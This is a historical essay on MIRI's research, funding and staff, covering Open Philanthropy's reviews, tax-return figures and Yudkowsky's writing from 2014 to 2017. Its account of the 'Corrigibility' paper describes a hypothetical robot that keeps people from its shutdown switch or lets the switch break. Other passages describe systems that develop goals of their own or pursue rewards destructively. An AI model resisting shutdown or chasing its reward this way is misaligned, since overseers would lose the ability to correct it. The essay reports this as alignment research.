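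Agent foundations outlasted the machine-learning agenda by seven years. In the autumn of 2018 Garrabrant and Demski published "Embedded Agency", a series of essays on the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Garrabrant later developed a new mathematical approach to cause and effect. Both men kept publishing while much of MIRI's other research stayed private, so for several years outsiders knew MIRI's research largely through agent foundations, its oldest program.

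Harlan (2024) reported in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time. Its new top priority was to persuade the public and governments to change course. It would still support some technical research, but policy and communications would probably rank higher, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). One reader praised the decision and guessed that it was painful for people who had devoted their lives to a technical solution. Another thought the new work might need quite different skills.

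The agent foundations team left soon afterwards. MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the others would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. Demski announced his own departure in a LessWrong post titled "Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding". They now had to find their own income for research that few other institutions had ever paid for.

A shortage of money is unlikely to have forced the decision. MIRI had two years of reserves at the end of that year, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024). It was also hiring, and it still employed researchers, but for different work. That April it had started a technical AI governance team with Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, who worked on questions such as how governments should treat AI models that anyone can download.

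Two of the twelve people in the table stayed on to lead the institute, Yudkowsky as chair of the board and Soares as president. Longterm Wiki still listed Soares as president in March 2026.

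## The grants and the growth of the budget

At the end of 2017 MIRI's research team was hardly larger than it had been two years before, but its income had more than tripled. The table shows contributions and spending from Form 990, the annual return that most American charities file with the tax authority. The figures come from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the nonprofit database of the news organization ProPublica.

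| Year | Contributions | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $702,093 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $947,787 |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $1,652,563 |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | $1,764,736 |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | $2,123,167 |

MIRI's own totals differ slightly from those on its tax returns. Malo Bourgon reported contributions of $1,584,109 for 2015, up 28% from 2014. For 2016 MIRI reported $2,285,200, up another 44%. The 2016 total is about $7,500 higher than the one on the tax return, and Bourgon warned that the staff often make small corrections to the donation records later.

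Outside accountants reviewed MIRI's accounts up to 2015 and have audited them since 2016, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. An auditor tests the books against evidence such as bank records, whereas a reviewer mostly asks questions and looks for anything odd. California requires an audit once a charity raises more than $2 million in a year, so MIRI's growth made an audit mandatory.

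The 2013 figures are not quite comparable with the later ones because MIRI switched in 2014 from cash accounting, which counts a gift when the money arrives, to accrual accounting, which counts it when the donor commits to it. Tax rules required MIRI to spread the resulting $663,840 adjustment over four years, according to Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a copy of the 2015 return. This added about $166,000 a year to MIRI's reported reserves until 2017, although nobody donated that money in those years.

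The growth in contributions in 2015 also depends on when one pledge is counted. An anonymous donor made a one-time contribution of $219,000 that year, and Siviq lists exactly $219,000 in unpaid pledges at year's end. This is almost certainly the same gift. Without it, contributions would have grown by about 10% instead of 28%.

### Who paid in 2015 and 2016

Peter Thiel, one of MIRI's largest donors, stopped giving in 2015. His foundation is on MIRI's list of donors who have given at least $500,000 in total, but Bourgon's review does not include the amount it gave each year.

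Returning donors gave less in 2015 than in 2014, partly because Thiel gave less and partly because Jed McCaleb did not repeat his gifts of $526,316 in 2013 and $104,822 in 2014. New funders more than made up the difference. Besides the anonymous $219,000, Malo Bourgon counted $166,943 from the Future of Life Institute and at least $137,023 from Raising for Effective Giving (a group that raises money from poker players) and its parent foundation. These three sources provided about a third of the year's contributions.

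The Future of Life Institute's main grant was $250,000 over three years for the agent foundations agenda. It would have paid for less than one researcher a year. MIRI also administered $49,310 for AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project on forecasting AI, and $36,750 for Ramana Kumar's work with Fallenstein on self-reference in a theorem prover.

In 2016 the largest contribution was $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, which accounted for about 70% of that year's increase in contributions. Without it, contributions would still have risen by about 13%. Blake Borgeson, who later joined the board, gave $300,000. The autumn fundraiser brought in $595,947, well short of its $750,000 target, but donors gave about $430,000 in December, when MIRI was not running a drive. Fewer than half of the 2015 donors gave again in 2016, but those who did gave 89% as much as all the 2015 donors had given the year before,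 compared with an average of 46% for American charities. MIRI therefore depended on a fairly small group of loyal and generous people.

### How Open Philanthropy reviewed the research

Open Philanthropy had made AI risk one of its priorities, partly because of informal conversations with MIRI over several years. But its staff found MIRI's research especially hard to judge, because few people in any academic field work on the same problems, so Open Philanthropy organized its own review. Nick Beckstead led the investigation, and Daniel Dewey did much of the work of evaluating the research.

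MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favor work by newer staff, because a larger grant would mostly pay for more newcomers and the funder wanted to know how good they were likely to be. Favoring newer staff also helped exclude older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of the funder's technical advisers.

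Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, and the other was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on systems that trust their successors. Two of the four advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each written paper in detail. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. One result, logical induction, was still confidential and not yet written up, so MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to compare their impressions.

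The reviewers thought most of the work was technically nontrivial but unremarkable. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the clear exception, and its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the five results combined to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers stressed the lack of a supervisor because they thought a supervised student would have done much more in that time. MIRI did not think a lack of supervision was slowing its research.

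Most of the advisers also did not think that solving the agenda's problems was crucial to making advanced AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within twenty years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world profoundly. But Open Philanthropy called its judgment of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought a version of the research could be quite valuable.

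MIRI had predicted in writing that, whether or not the work was good, the reviewers would probably not be impressed unless they had much more time to discuss it. If that is right, their verdict is weak evidence, since they would have reacted much the same way to a real advance. But anyone doing weak research could make the same argument. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the difficulty and could not think of a better method. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later added that the funder had left out the one paper MIRI had written with academic publication in mind, which a leading AI conference accepted. The reviewers might have liked that paper more, although they could not have judged from it whether the agenda as a whole was useful.

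Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem and others afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. It worried that MIRI had little contact with academics and that only Taylor had much practical experience of machine learning.

### Why it paid anyway

Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI in 2016 despite "strong reservations". Much of its reasoning was about uncertainty. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when almost nobody else did, and few people were qualified to say whether its approach was wrong. Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. Even if he was right, other funders were unlikely to support MIRI, because its research was so far from what they normally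 funded.

The funder also wanted more people, and more kinds of people, in the field. It thought MIRI was unusually pessimistic about whether standard safety methods would work, and that somebody should look for ways they might fail. It hoped for better results from the new machine-learning agenda, which was too recent to review. Its advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having described the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001. Part of the money was a "participation grant", because the review had taken so much of the senior staff's time.

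These are respectable reasons, but few of them depend on the agent foundations research succeeding. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI mostly for its past influence, its pessimism and the chance that the reviewers were wrong.

Open Philanthropy's staff found it hard to choose an amount and thought they could defend anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The higher figure, for two years, would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Soares told Beckstead that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI had an annual budget of $3 million to $4 million and two years of reserves. That budget would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight others, and he would put any further money into prizes for open problems. Open Philanthropy settled on $500,000 for one year because it thought that amount would best signal its attitude. It expected to give similar sums to good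 academic researchers, although it did not think MIRI's research alone was as valuable as theirs.

It also said there was a strong chance of another grant the following year. After two years, however, MIRI would need to show a clearer case for its theoretical work, impressive results from its machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

### Soares's reply

Soares answered the reviews in writing and then explained part of the disagreement to donors in his autumn appeal. He thought that only a small fraction of the possible designs for an AI more intelligent than people were "alignable", meaning that engineers could get them to pursue the right goals. He believed the most useful thing a new alignment researcher could do was help make sure that the first general AI had one of these designs, which he considered unlikely unless its makers had a principled understanding of how it reasoned.

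The advisers had said that MIRI's theory would not help much with deep learning. Soares hoped the theory would inspire people to build something easier to understand, so he did not need it to fit the systems of 2016 very well. But his hope depended on AI developers adopting the new methods before deep learning produced advanced AI. The advisers' strongest criticism concerned the case where developers did not adopt them, and the most capable AI systems built since then have come from deep learning.

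MIRI acknowledged that the reviews were "generally quite critical" but hoped that further discussion would bring the two sides closer. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum was less hopeful, and pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given about $5.5 million to start Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley, eleven times what it gave MIRI. The critic doubted that experts needed long conversations with MIRI to see the value of its work, and bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favorable.

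The people who had investigated MIRI were more favorable in private than this suggests. That winter Dewey and Beckstead publicly recommended MIRI to individual donors. MIRI thought these recommendations may have contributed to its strong fundraising in December.

### Dewey's critique of July 2017

In July 2017 Dewey, who was then leading Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own view of "highly reliable agent design". This is the part of agent foundations that includes logical uncertainty, decision theory and Vingean reflection, but not corrigibility or the problem of telling a system what people want.

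Dewey began by summarizing the best argument he had found for the research. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and with many designs, people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough. Anyone who builds such a system without a satisfying account of how it should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even a small one could be catastrophic, so it is safest to develop that account first. Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed version, but no attempt seemed to capture MIRI's views or to be very persuasive. Someone replying for MIRI called his summary decent but wanted to reword the step about small mistakes.

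Dewey agreed with much of the argument. He also agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that basic science done purely out of dissatisfaction with the available explanations had an excellent record. He cited Alan Turing and John Nash, among others.

Dewey's main doubt was whether the results would ever apply to real machines. MIRI wanted a complete description of good reasoning that follows from a few attractive principles, but he could not find any case where someone had used such a description to design or fix an AI system. AIXI, the mathematical description of an ideal learner, was already close to what MIRI was looking for. Two accomplished researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but he knew of no one who had applied it to a real system. A practical version of MIRI's theory would also have to be an approximation, which might lose the properties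 that made the theory attractive.

Dewey also thought that a promising line of research would have won over more AI researchers. He accepted that MIRI's unusual style and its distance from universities explained some of the lack of interest, but researchers at Berkeley had taken up corrigibility and value specification, which also came from MIRI. If the style was the problem, it should have put them off those subjects too.

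Dewey himself gave the best argument against this point. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a major advance in philosophy, yet very few philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on poor communication. He did not excuse the rest of the research in the same way, because a few philosophers had studied the decision theory seriously and convinced him that it was good, and he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had done the same for the other work.

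Because of these doubts, Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that the research would significantly help people build safe AI, assuming that it matured and that little other alignment work took place. But Christiano had proposed training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and Dewey thought that something of this kind would probably work and leave little for MIRI's theory to add. He therefore lowered his estimate to about 10%, which he considered the right number for deciding what to fund.

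Although ten percent is a low estimate, a funder that thinks AI could cause a catastrophe might still gladly pay a few million dollars for that chance of significant help, especially if few others are trying the same thing. Krakovna argued along these lines in August 2017, writing that MIRI relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Dewey said that his respect for MIRI's researchers raised the lowest estimate he was willing to give. He also expected parts of his essay to turn out to be mistaken. Several of his colleagues disagreed with it, and he published it without trying to settle every dispute.

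### The $3.75 million grant

Three months later Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. This was two and a half times the 2016 grant and not far below the $1.5 million a year it had decided against at the time.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons for the grant. The first is that a machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy does not name the researcher, but says that they were interested in AI safety and that the field generally, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers, regarded them as outstanding. Until then, it had found nobody with similar credentials who was comparably excited about MIRI's research. The second is that Open Philanthropy had by then made several other grants in AI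 safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

One anonymous review is not much evidence that the research is good, particularly after so many lukewarm ones, because a funder that asks enough experts will probably find an enthusiast eventually. But Open Philanthropy concluded only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One very good judge can reasonably change a funder's mind about that, even if most of the others remain unconvinced. On balance, its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy skeptical, and it said that it would not normally give a laboratory this much on the strength of one review.

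The explanation does not mention the machine-learning agenda. In 2016 that agenda was one reason for expecting MIRI to improve, and Taylor was the one researcher with the practical experience the funder wanted. By October 2017 she had left and MIRI had scaled back her program. The theoretical research that the reviewers had liked least in 2016 was now the main scientific reason for giving more.

The critic lost the $1,000 bet, and described the experience as having left them "wiser, albeit poorer".

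Open Philanthropy wanted to fund about half of MIRI's annual budget, mostly for the salaries of researchers, engineers and support staff. The yearly payment of $1.25 million was half of $2.5 million, the top of MIRI's forecast range for 2017. It was about 59% of what MIRI actually spent that year and about 45% of the $2.8 million MIRI planned to spend in 2018.

### What the grant pages disclose about Muehlhauser

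Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, worked for Open Philanthropy when it made both grants. The main text of the two grant pages does not mention him. The judgments stated for the 2016 grant were mainly those of Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky, and Beckstead was the investigator for the 2017 grant. There is no sign that Muehlhauser took part in either decision.

MIRI's former director worked for Open Philanthropy, but the first grant does not look like a favor to his old employer. It came with a long public list of criticisms and was a third of the yearly sum MIRI could have used. Open Philanthropy also disclosed the possible conflict involving Christiano and said that MIRI's staff had read its account before publication. But a donor who used the grants as a guide to MIRI's quality would have wanted to know about the former director's job too. One sentence saying that he had stayed out of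 the decisions, if he had, would have been enough.

### Cryptocurrency and the fundraiser of December 2017

In July, a few months before the Open Philanthropy grant, MIRI announced its largest donation up to then, $1.01 million from an anonymous investor in Ethereum, a network whose digital currency rose steeply in price that year. A year later a different Ethereum investor, based in Canada, gave $1.02 million through a fund that let Canadians donate with a tax advantage, as MIRI told supporters in the summer of 2018.

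People who had made money from cryptocurrency became very important to MIRI. McCaleb, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, and three anonymous Ethereum investors are five of the twelve donors on MIRI's list of those who gave at least $500,000. Their gifts can be very large but are hard to plan for, because they depend on unpredictable cryptocurrency prices and on people who may not give again.

MIRI's year-end fundraiser had targets of $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million. Reaching the first would fund its growth plans for 2018, and reaching the second would extend them through 2019. The third would let it hire about twice as quickly or pay higher salaries. Donors passed all three before 27 December. MIRI had stopped running its own matching drives in 2015, but it joined a matching challenge that three donors had organized for ten charities, and received the maximum of $300,000.

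MIRI probably raised far more in December 2017 than its top target. It had counted about $3.16 million by the start of the month, including the Ethereum gift and the first $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy. It reported $5.85 million for the whole year on its tax return, which leaves about $2.7 million for December. This also suggests that MIRI reported only the first installment of the Open Philanthropy grant in 2017. If it had reported all three years of the grant, almost nothing would be left for the fundraiser, which raised more than $1 million.

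### What the money bought

Most of the additional spending went to paying people. The table gives the wages on MIRI's tax returns, without benefits or payroll taxes, and its net assets (what it owned minus what it owed). The last column shows how long those assets would have lasted at the following year's rate of spending.

| Year | Wages | Share of spending | Reserves at year's end | Months they would last |
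|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $301,389 | 43% | $1,778,189 | 23 |
| 2014 | $438,337 | 46% | $2,186,119 | 16 |
| 2015 | $628,510 | 38% | $2,256,838 | 15 |
| 2016 | $945,315 | 54% | $3,103,359 | 18 |
| 2017 | $1,165,585 | 55% | $7,646,931 | 25 |

The share fell in 2015 because MIRI spent so much on other things. According to Siviq, MIRI paid $309,926 for conferences and meetings that year, which is consistent with its six summer workshops and the Summer Fellows Program. It also paid $171,459 in legal fees, more than twice what it spent on office space, and the return does not show what they were for. It spent another $201,956 on outside services, which may include payments to some of the researchers who worked for MIRI from elsewhere. MIRI also gave the University of California a $20,000 grant for Stuart Russell's research.

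MIRI's spending on pay, including benefits and payroll taxes, rose by half in 2016, from $730,162 to $1,101,325, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024), the filing for that year. Total spending rose by only 7%, because MIRI spent about $239,000 less on other costs. MIRI did not add many researchers in 2016, but it was the first year in which it paid all four fellows hired in 2015 for twelve months, since three of them had started in August or later. It also hired office staff, including a fundraiser, and its fundraising costs rose from $17,184 to $69,133.

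Little of the money went to the executive director. ProPublica lists Soares's pay as $70,000 in both 2016 and 2017. Wages for people who were not officers rose from $80,257 in 2013 to $864,521 in 2017.

MIRI's own estimates of its runway were lower than those in the table. It said it began 2016 with enough money for twelve months, but its net assets would have lasted fifteen. Most of the difference is money that donors had set aside for a particular purpose or period. Without that money, MIRI had $1,830,040, almost exactly a year's spending.

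In 2017 MIRI received money much faster than it could use it, and spent the equivalent of 36% of that year's contributions. In April it had expected to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million, but so many researchers left that its spending was at the bottom of that range according to its tax return, and lower still by its own estimate. Its reserves rose by $4.5 million, about $730,000 more than the difference between its income and its spending. Most of that excess probably came from investment gains.

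MIRI decided to keep eighteen months of spending in reserve instead of twelve, and told good applicants for research posts that it would generally pay whatever they needed. It told long-standing supporters, whom it had asked two years earlier for money to hire five more mathematicians, that this might be a better year than usual to give to other projects. In 2018 it spent $3.66 million, having planned to spend $2.8 million. Its highest-paid employee that year, Edward Kmett, earned more than twice as much as Soares.

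### How far MIRI depended on one funder

Open Philanthropy provided about 22% of MIRI's contributions in 2016 and about 21% in 2017, if only the first installment of the larger grant counts. Its grants equaled 28% of MIRI's spending in 2016 and 59% in 2017. The comparison with spending makes MIRI look more dependent than it was, because MIRI saved so much of its other income in 2017. If Open Philanthropy had withdrawn at the end of that year, MIRI could still have paid for all of 2018 from its reserves and had about $4 million left.

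MIRI needed $2.8 million for its 2018 plan. Open Philanthropy provided $1.25 million, leaving about $1.55 million to raise elsewhere, roughly as much as MIRI had raised from all donors in 2015. Without the grant, it would have been harder to keep growing, because MIRI would have needed the full $2.8 million from other donors. It had raised that much from them only in 2017, with the help of a cryptocurrency boom.

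MIRI also depended on one person at the funder more than these shares suggest. Beckstead investigated both of Open Philanthropy's grants and recommended MIRI to individual donors in 2016. In 2018, as departing administrator of the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate source of grants, he also recommended that it give MIRI $489,000, according to MIRI. If he had lost confidence in the institute, it could have received less money from all of these sources.

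In 2016, Open Philanthropy warned that it was unlikely to continue its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. But it became more committed after 2017, recommending another $2,652,500 over two years in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020, the latter about as much as MIRI spent that year.

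## What Yudkowsky did between 2014 and 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, but Muehlhauser and then Soares directed it in these years. Yudkowsky was a research fellow, the same post that LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant took up in 2015. After 2014 his name rarely appeared on MIRI's technical papers. Meanwhile he finished a long novel, published two books and a series of essays, and wrote much of an online reference work on AI alignment. He may have withdrawn from research as the mathematicians took over, or he may have moved to a different job, deciding what MIRI should work on and explaining the alignment problem to everyone else.

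### Mathematics in 2014

In 2014 Yudkowsky was still doing mathematics with the rest of the team. After a workshop that May, MIRI released his report on "tiling" for agents that make choices in stages. An agent tiles if the successors it builds keep its goals and its way of reasoning, like identical tiles laid side by side. The agent foundations agenda calls this problem Vingean reflection. He also co-wrote two papers on programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and a handbook chapter with Nick Bostrom on the ethics of AI.

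His best-known paper of the year is "Corrigibility", written with Soares, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which made an AI's willingness to accept correction a research problem of its own. A robot that expects 100 points for finishing its job, but only 10 if someone presses a switch to shut it down, has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If its makers raise the reward for shutting down to 200 points, it has a reason to press the switch itself. Armstrong's indifferent agent would get an extra 90 points for shutting down in the original case, so that it expects 100 either way.

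But a robot that does not care about the switch has no reason to keep it working either. If repairing the switch would lower its score by even one point, the robot will let it break, and it may build other machines that have no switch. The paper does not find a design that meets all its requirements.

It is hard to say how much of this was Yudkowsky's work. He is the third of four authors, and MIRI announced the paper as a product of its whole research team.

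### A novel and a book in 2015

In March 2015 Yudkowsky finished *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he had been publishing online in instalments since 2010. In this version, Harry grows up in a scientist's house and investigates magic by experiment. Shortly before the novel ended, MIRI released *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a collection of more than 300 of Yudkowsky's essays on how people reason badly and how they might do better. MIRI presents the essays as useful background for understanding its research.

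Yudkowsky spent most of 2015 on work other than these two projects. He had written most of the essays between 2006 and 2009, and the novel was in its last chapters when the year began. Both projects brought readers to MIRI, some of whom became donors or recruits.

Some of Yudkowsky's work in this period was on decision theory. In his review of 2015, Malo Bourgon reported that Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares had improved their understanding of the decision theory MIRI favored, both technically and philosophically. Bourgon listed the results by Yudkowsky and Soares as unpublished. They were published two years later, so a count of 2015 papers does not include them.

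### Arbital and the Stanford talk

MIRI planned for Yudkowsky to spend the year from August 2016 splitting his time between research problems and expository writing about alignment theory. Much of his expository writing appeared on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. Each page defined one idea or problem and linked to the others a reader would need, as in an encyclopedia.

By the time he wrote these pages, Yudkowsky had changed his mind about what people should build first. In 2004 he had proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI should aim for what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. On Arbital he still treated this as a goal for the distant future, but in a passage that Rob Bensinger quoted at MIRI's October 2016 question session, he called it "not intended as something you'd do with the first AI". Bensinger added that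 the first general systems should probably have much more limited abilities and more modest goals. Yudkowsky's new position was a considerable retreat from his original aim for the institute, which he had founded to build a self-improving AI that would be good for everyone.

It also became MIRI's official position. In the strategy that accompanied its December 2017 fundraiser, MIRI (2017) hoped for an aligned AI with only the abilities needed to end the period of greatest danger, because every extra ability would make alignment harder.

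Another of his Arbital pages, "Optimization Daemons", is about what can go wrong when a search for good solutions finds something that also searches. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but it produced brains that want food, company and entertainment, and that invented birth control. If engineers select an AI for its score on some task, they might similarly get a system with its own goal, which served the task well enough during training. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) names this page, with pieces by Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor, among the discussions that led the staff to take up "subsystem alignment", the problem of keeping the parts of a system from working against the whole. Subsystem alignment became one of the four divisions of the agent foundations agenda when Garrabrant reorganized the agenda in 2017.

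MIRI planned to turn the expository writing into overviews of the whole subject. In March 2017 it had a large amount of material ready and expected a "likely rather long" edit. MIRI's publication list includes no such overview by Yudkowsky.

In May 2016 Yudkowsky gave a talk at Stanford University, "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start", as that year's distinguished speaker in the university's symbolic systems program. He took his main example from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water. In his version, a robot gets 1 point if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The robot fills the cauldron but can never be certain that it is full. If another bucket would raise the probability that it is full from 99.99% to 99.999%, the robot fetches one, because flooding the floor does not lower its score.

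Yudkowsky pointed out that the obvious fix, penalizing the robot for side effects, could also fail, because an AI told to cure cancer with as little other effect on the world as possible might make sure that the patient still dies. Another fix is an off switch, which brings back the difficulties described in "Corrigibility". The talk starts with a cartoon and introduces several of MIRI's research problems without any mathematics. Yudkowsky spoke again that autumn at a New York University conference on the ethics of AI.

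He was also looking for a much larger audience. At the October 2016 session, Bourgon said that Yudkowsky and the writer Sam Harris had been discussing a joint book or a recorded conversation. The book did not appear, but Harris released a podcast episode with Yudkowsky in February 2018.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares published "Functional Decision Theory" in October 2017. Yudkowsky had described an early version of the theory, timeless decision theory, in 2010. Wei Dai, the engineer who questioned Soares about his growth plans in 2015, had proposed another early version, updateless decision theory. Bourgon called functional decision theory a slightly modified form of Dai's theory.

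The standard test for such theories is Newcomb's problem. You may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast your choice. She put the million in box B only if she expected you to leave box A.

Causal decision theory, the most widely held view among philosophers who specialize in the subject, tells you to count only what your choice can bring about. The money is already in place. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking box B alone is worth

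p × $1,000,000,

and taking both is worth

p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The second is larger whatever p is, so you should take both boxes. But people who reason this way nearly always find box B empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares look at how the predictor knows. Suppose she made her forecast by running an accurate model of how you decide. Then the same procedure has run twice, once in her model and once in your head, and both runs give the same answer for the same reason that two calculators agree on 6 × 7. Functional decision theory tells you to choose as if you were setting the output of that procedure everywhere it runs. If the procedure's output is "take only B", the expected payment is

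0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

If its output is "take both", the predictor has probably left box B empty, and the expected payment is

0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

So you should leave the thousand dollars behind. The procedure you use to choose had already affected the money through the predictor's model, without your choice today changing the past.

Evidential decision theory, the main rival to the causal view, also recommends taking one box, because taking it is good evidence that the box is full. It differs from functional decision theory when a choice is evidence of something that does not depend on it. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a certain gene causes both cancer and a taste for tobacco. On the usual reading, evidential decision theory recommends that someone who would enjoy smoking abstain, since smoking would be evidence that they have the gene. Functional decision theory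 recommends smoking. Whether they have the gene was not determined by a model of their decision, so no output of their decision procedure could change it.

Functional decision theory does not solve the problem that the agent foundations agenda had left open, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. If your procedure outputs "take only B", asking what would happen if it had output "take both" is like asking what would follow if 6 × 7 were 43. MIRI calls such questions logical counterfactuals and uses functional decision theory mainly as a framework for studying them.

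#### The bomb in the left-hand box

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, made one of the sharpest objections in "A Critique of Functional Decision Theory", posted to LessWrong in 2019. In his example, you must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor put a bomb in it if she expected you to take the right-hand one. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. You find a note in which she explains that she predicted you would take the right-hand box, and you can see the bomb in the left-hand one.

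It seems obvious that you should pay the $100. Functional decision theory tells you to take the bomb. An agent whose procedure says "left" almost always finds no bomb and pays nothing, and an agent whose procedure says "right" almost always pays $100. If D is the value in dollars that you put on your life, the expected losses are

D/10²⁴ for "left" and about $100 for "right".

"Left" has the higher expected value unless D is more than $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks this refutes the theory, because you know exactly what each box contains, and a theory of rational choice should not require you to burn to death to save $100.

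Abram Demski and other defenders answered that the example covers only the one case in a trillion trillion where the procedure does badly. Someone who could choose how to behave before the prediction was made would choose "left" and expect to keep their money and be unharmed. On this view, we should judge a decision procedure by how it does across all possible situations, including the ones it prevents.

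The two sides seem to want different things from a decision theory. MacAskill wants to know which act is rational for someone already looking at the bomb, and his answer is persuasive. Soares had said at the 2016 session that MIRI approached the subject by asking how to program a deterministic robot to solve such problems reliably. An engineer must choose the program before the robot meets the predictor, so the defenders' standard suits MIRI's purpose better than it suits ordinary life.

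Bensinger said at the same session that no leading decision theorist had given MIRI's work a significant public endorsement. *The Journal of Philosophy* published a related paper by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein in 2020, so its referees must have taken the ideas seriously. The longer paper with Yudkowsky as first author is still a preprint on MIRI's list.

### The essays and the book of 2017

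Yudkowsky's other writing that autumn was for general readers. In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", he described a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought that people already have other signs of fire, and that an alarm is useful because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He argued that no event would do the same for AGI, so there would be no moment, well in advance, when everybody agreed that it was time to worry.

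He added cases in which even the inventors did not see an invention coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. These examples support his conclusion that experts' feeling that a technology is far away is weak evidence that it is. They don't support much more than that, since many inventions that experts expected soon took decades.

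MIRI (2017) announced a new dialogue by Yudkowsky, "Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia", about how to make a system safe. Someone with ordinary paranoia worries that a thief will steal a website's list of passwords, and encrypts the list. Someone with a security mindset notices that the thief may steal the key too, and has the site store only scrambled versions of the passwords, which it can check but not reverse. The second design is safer because it relies on fewer assumptions. MIRI wanted AI developers to be able to explain their systems' safety in this way, and referred readers to the dialogue for details in its December strategy.

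In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky asks when a person can reasonably expect to do better than the experts and institutions in a field. His answer depends on incentives. Hospitals may go on giving sick babies a harmful feeding formula after doctors know of a better one, because no single doctor, company or regulator gains by being the first to change. In such a case an outsider can be right about the formula without being cleverer than the doctors. The book can be read as a late and partial reply to Karnofsky's complaint that MIRI's staff overrated their own rationality. It gives reasons why a small group might see something that a whole field has missed, but the group still has to judge its own competence honestly.

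In late 2017, Yudkowsky replied to the Google engineer François Chollet, who had argued that AI would not improve itself explosively. MIRI's *January 2018 newsletter* (2018) mentions the reply along with *Warnings*, a book by two counterterrorism experts that profiles Yudkowsky as someone whose predictions of disaster might deserve attention.

### Who wrote MIRI's papers

The table counts the articles on MIRI's publication list by the year the list gives them. Many have several authors, so one article can count in more than one column.

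| Year | Articles | Yudkowsky | Soares | Fallenstein | Any of the four hired in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 2015 | 14 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 2016 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 2017 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 7 | 20 | 16 | 16 |

The two 2014 articles in the last column are LaVictoire's, from before he joined. Of the 33 articles from 2015 to 2017, 14 had at least one of the new fellows as an author, and two had Yudkowsky as an author.

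Yudkowsky's publications fell from five to zero in 2015, when Critch and Garrabrant arrived too late to publish much and LaVictoire and Taylor had only just begun. The timing therefore does not quite fit the impression of a founder making way for the people he had hired. Soares and Fallenstein, who had been there since early 2014, wrote most of that year's papers, several of which reported older work. If anyone took over Yudkowsky's share of the writing, it was these two. Soares is the more surprising of them, because he was on 15 articles in those three years, one more than the four new fellows together, although Bourgon did not count him as a researcher after he became director.

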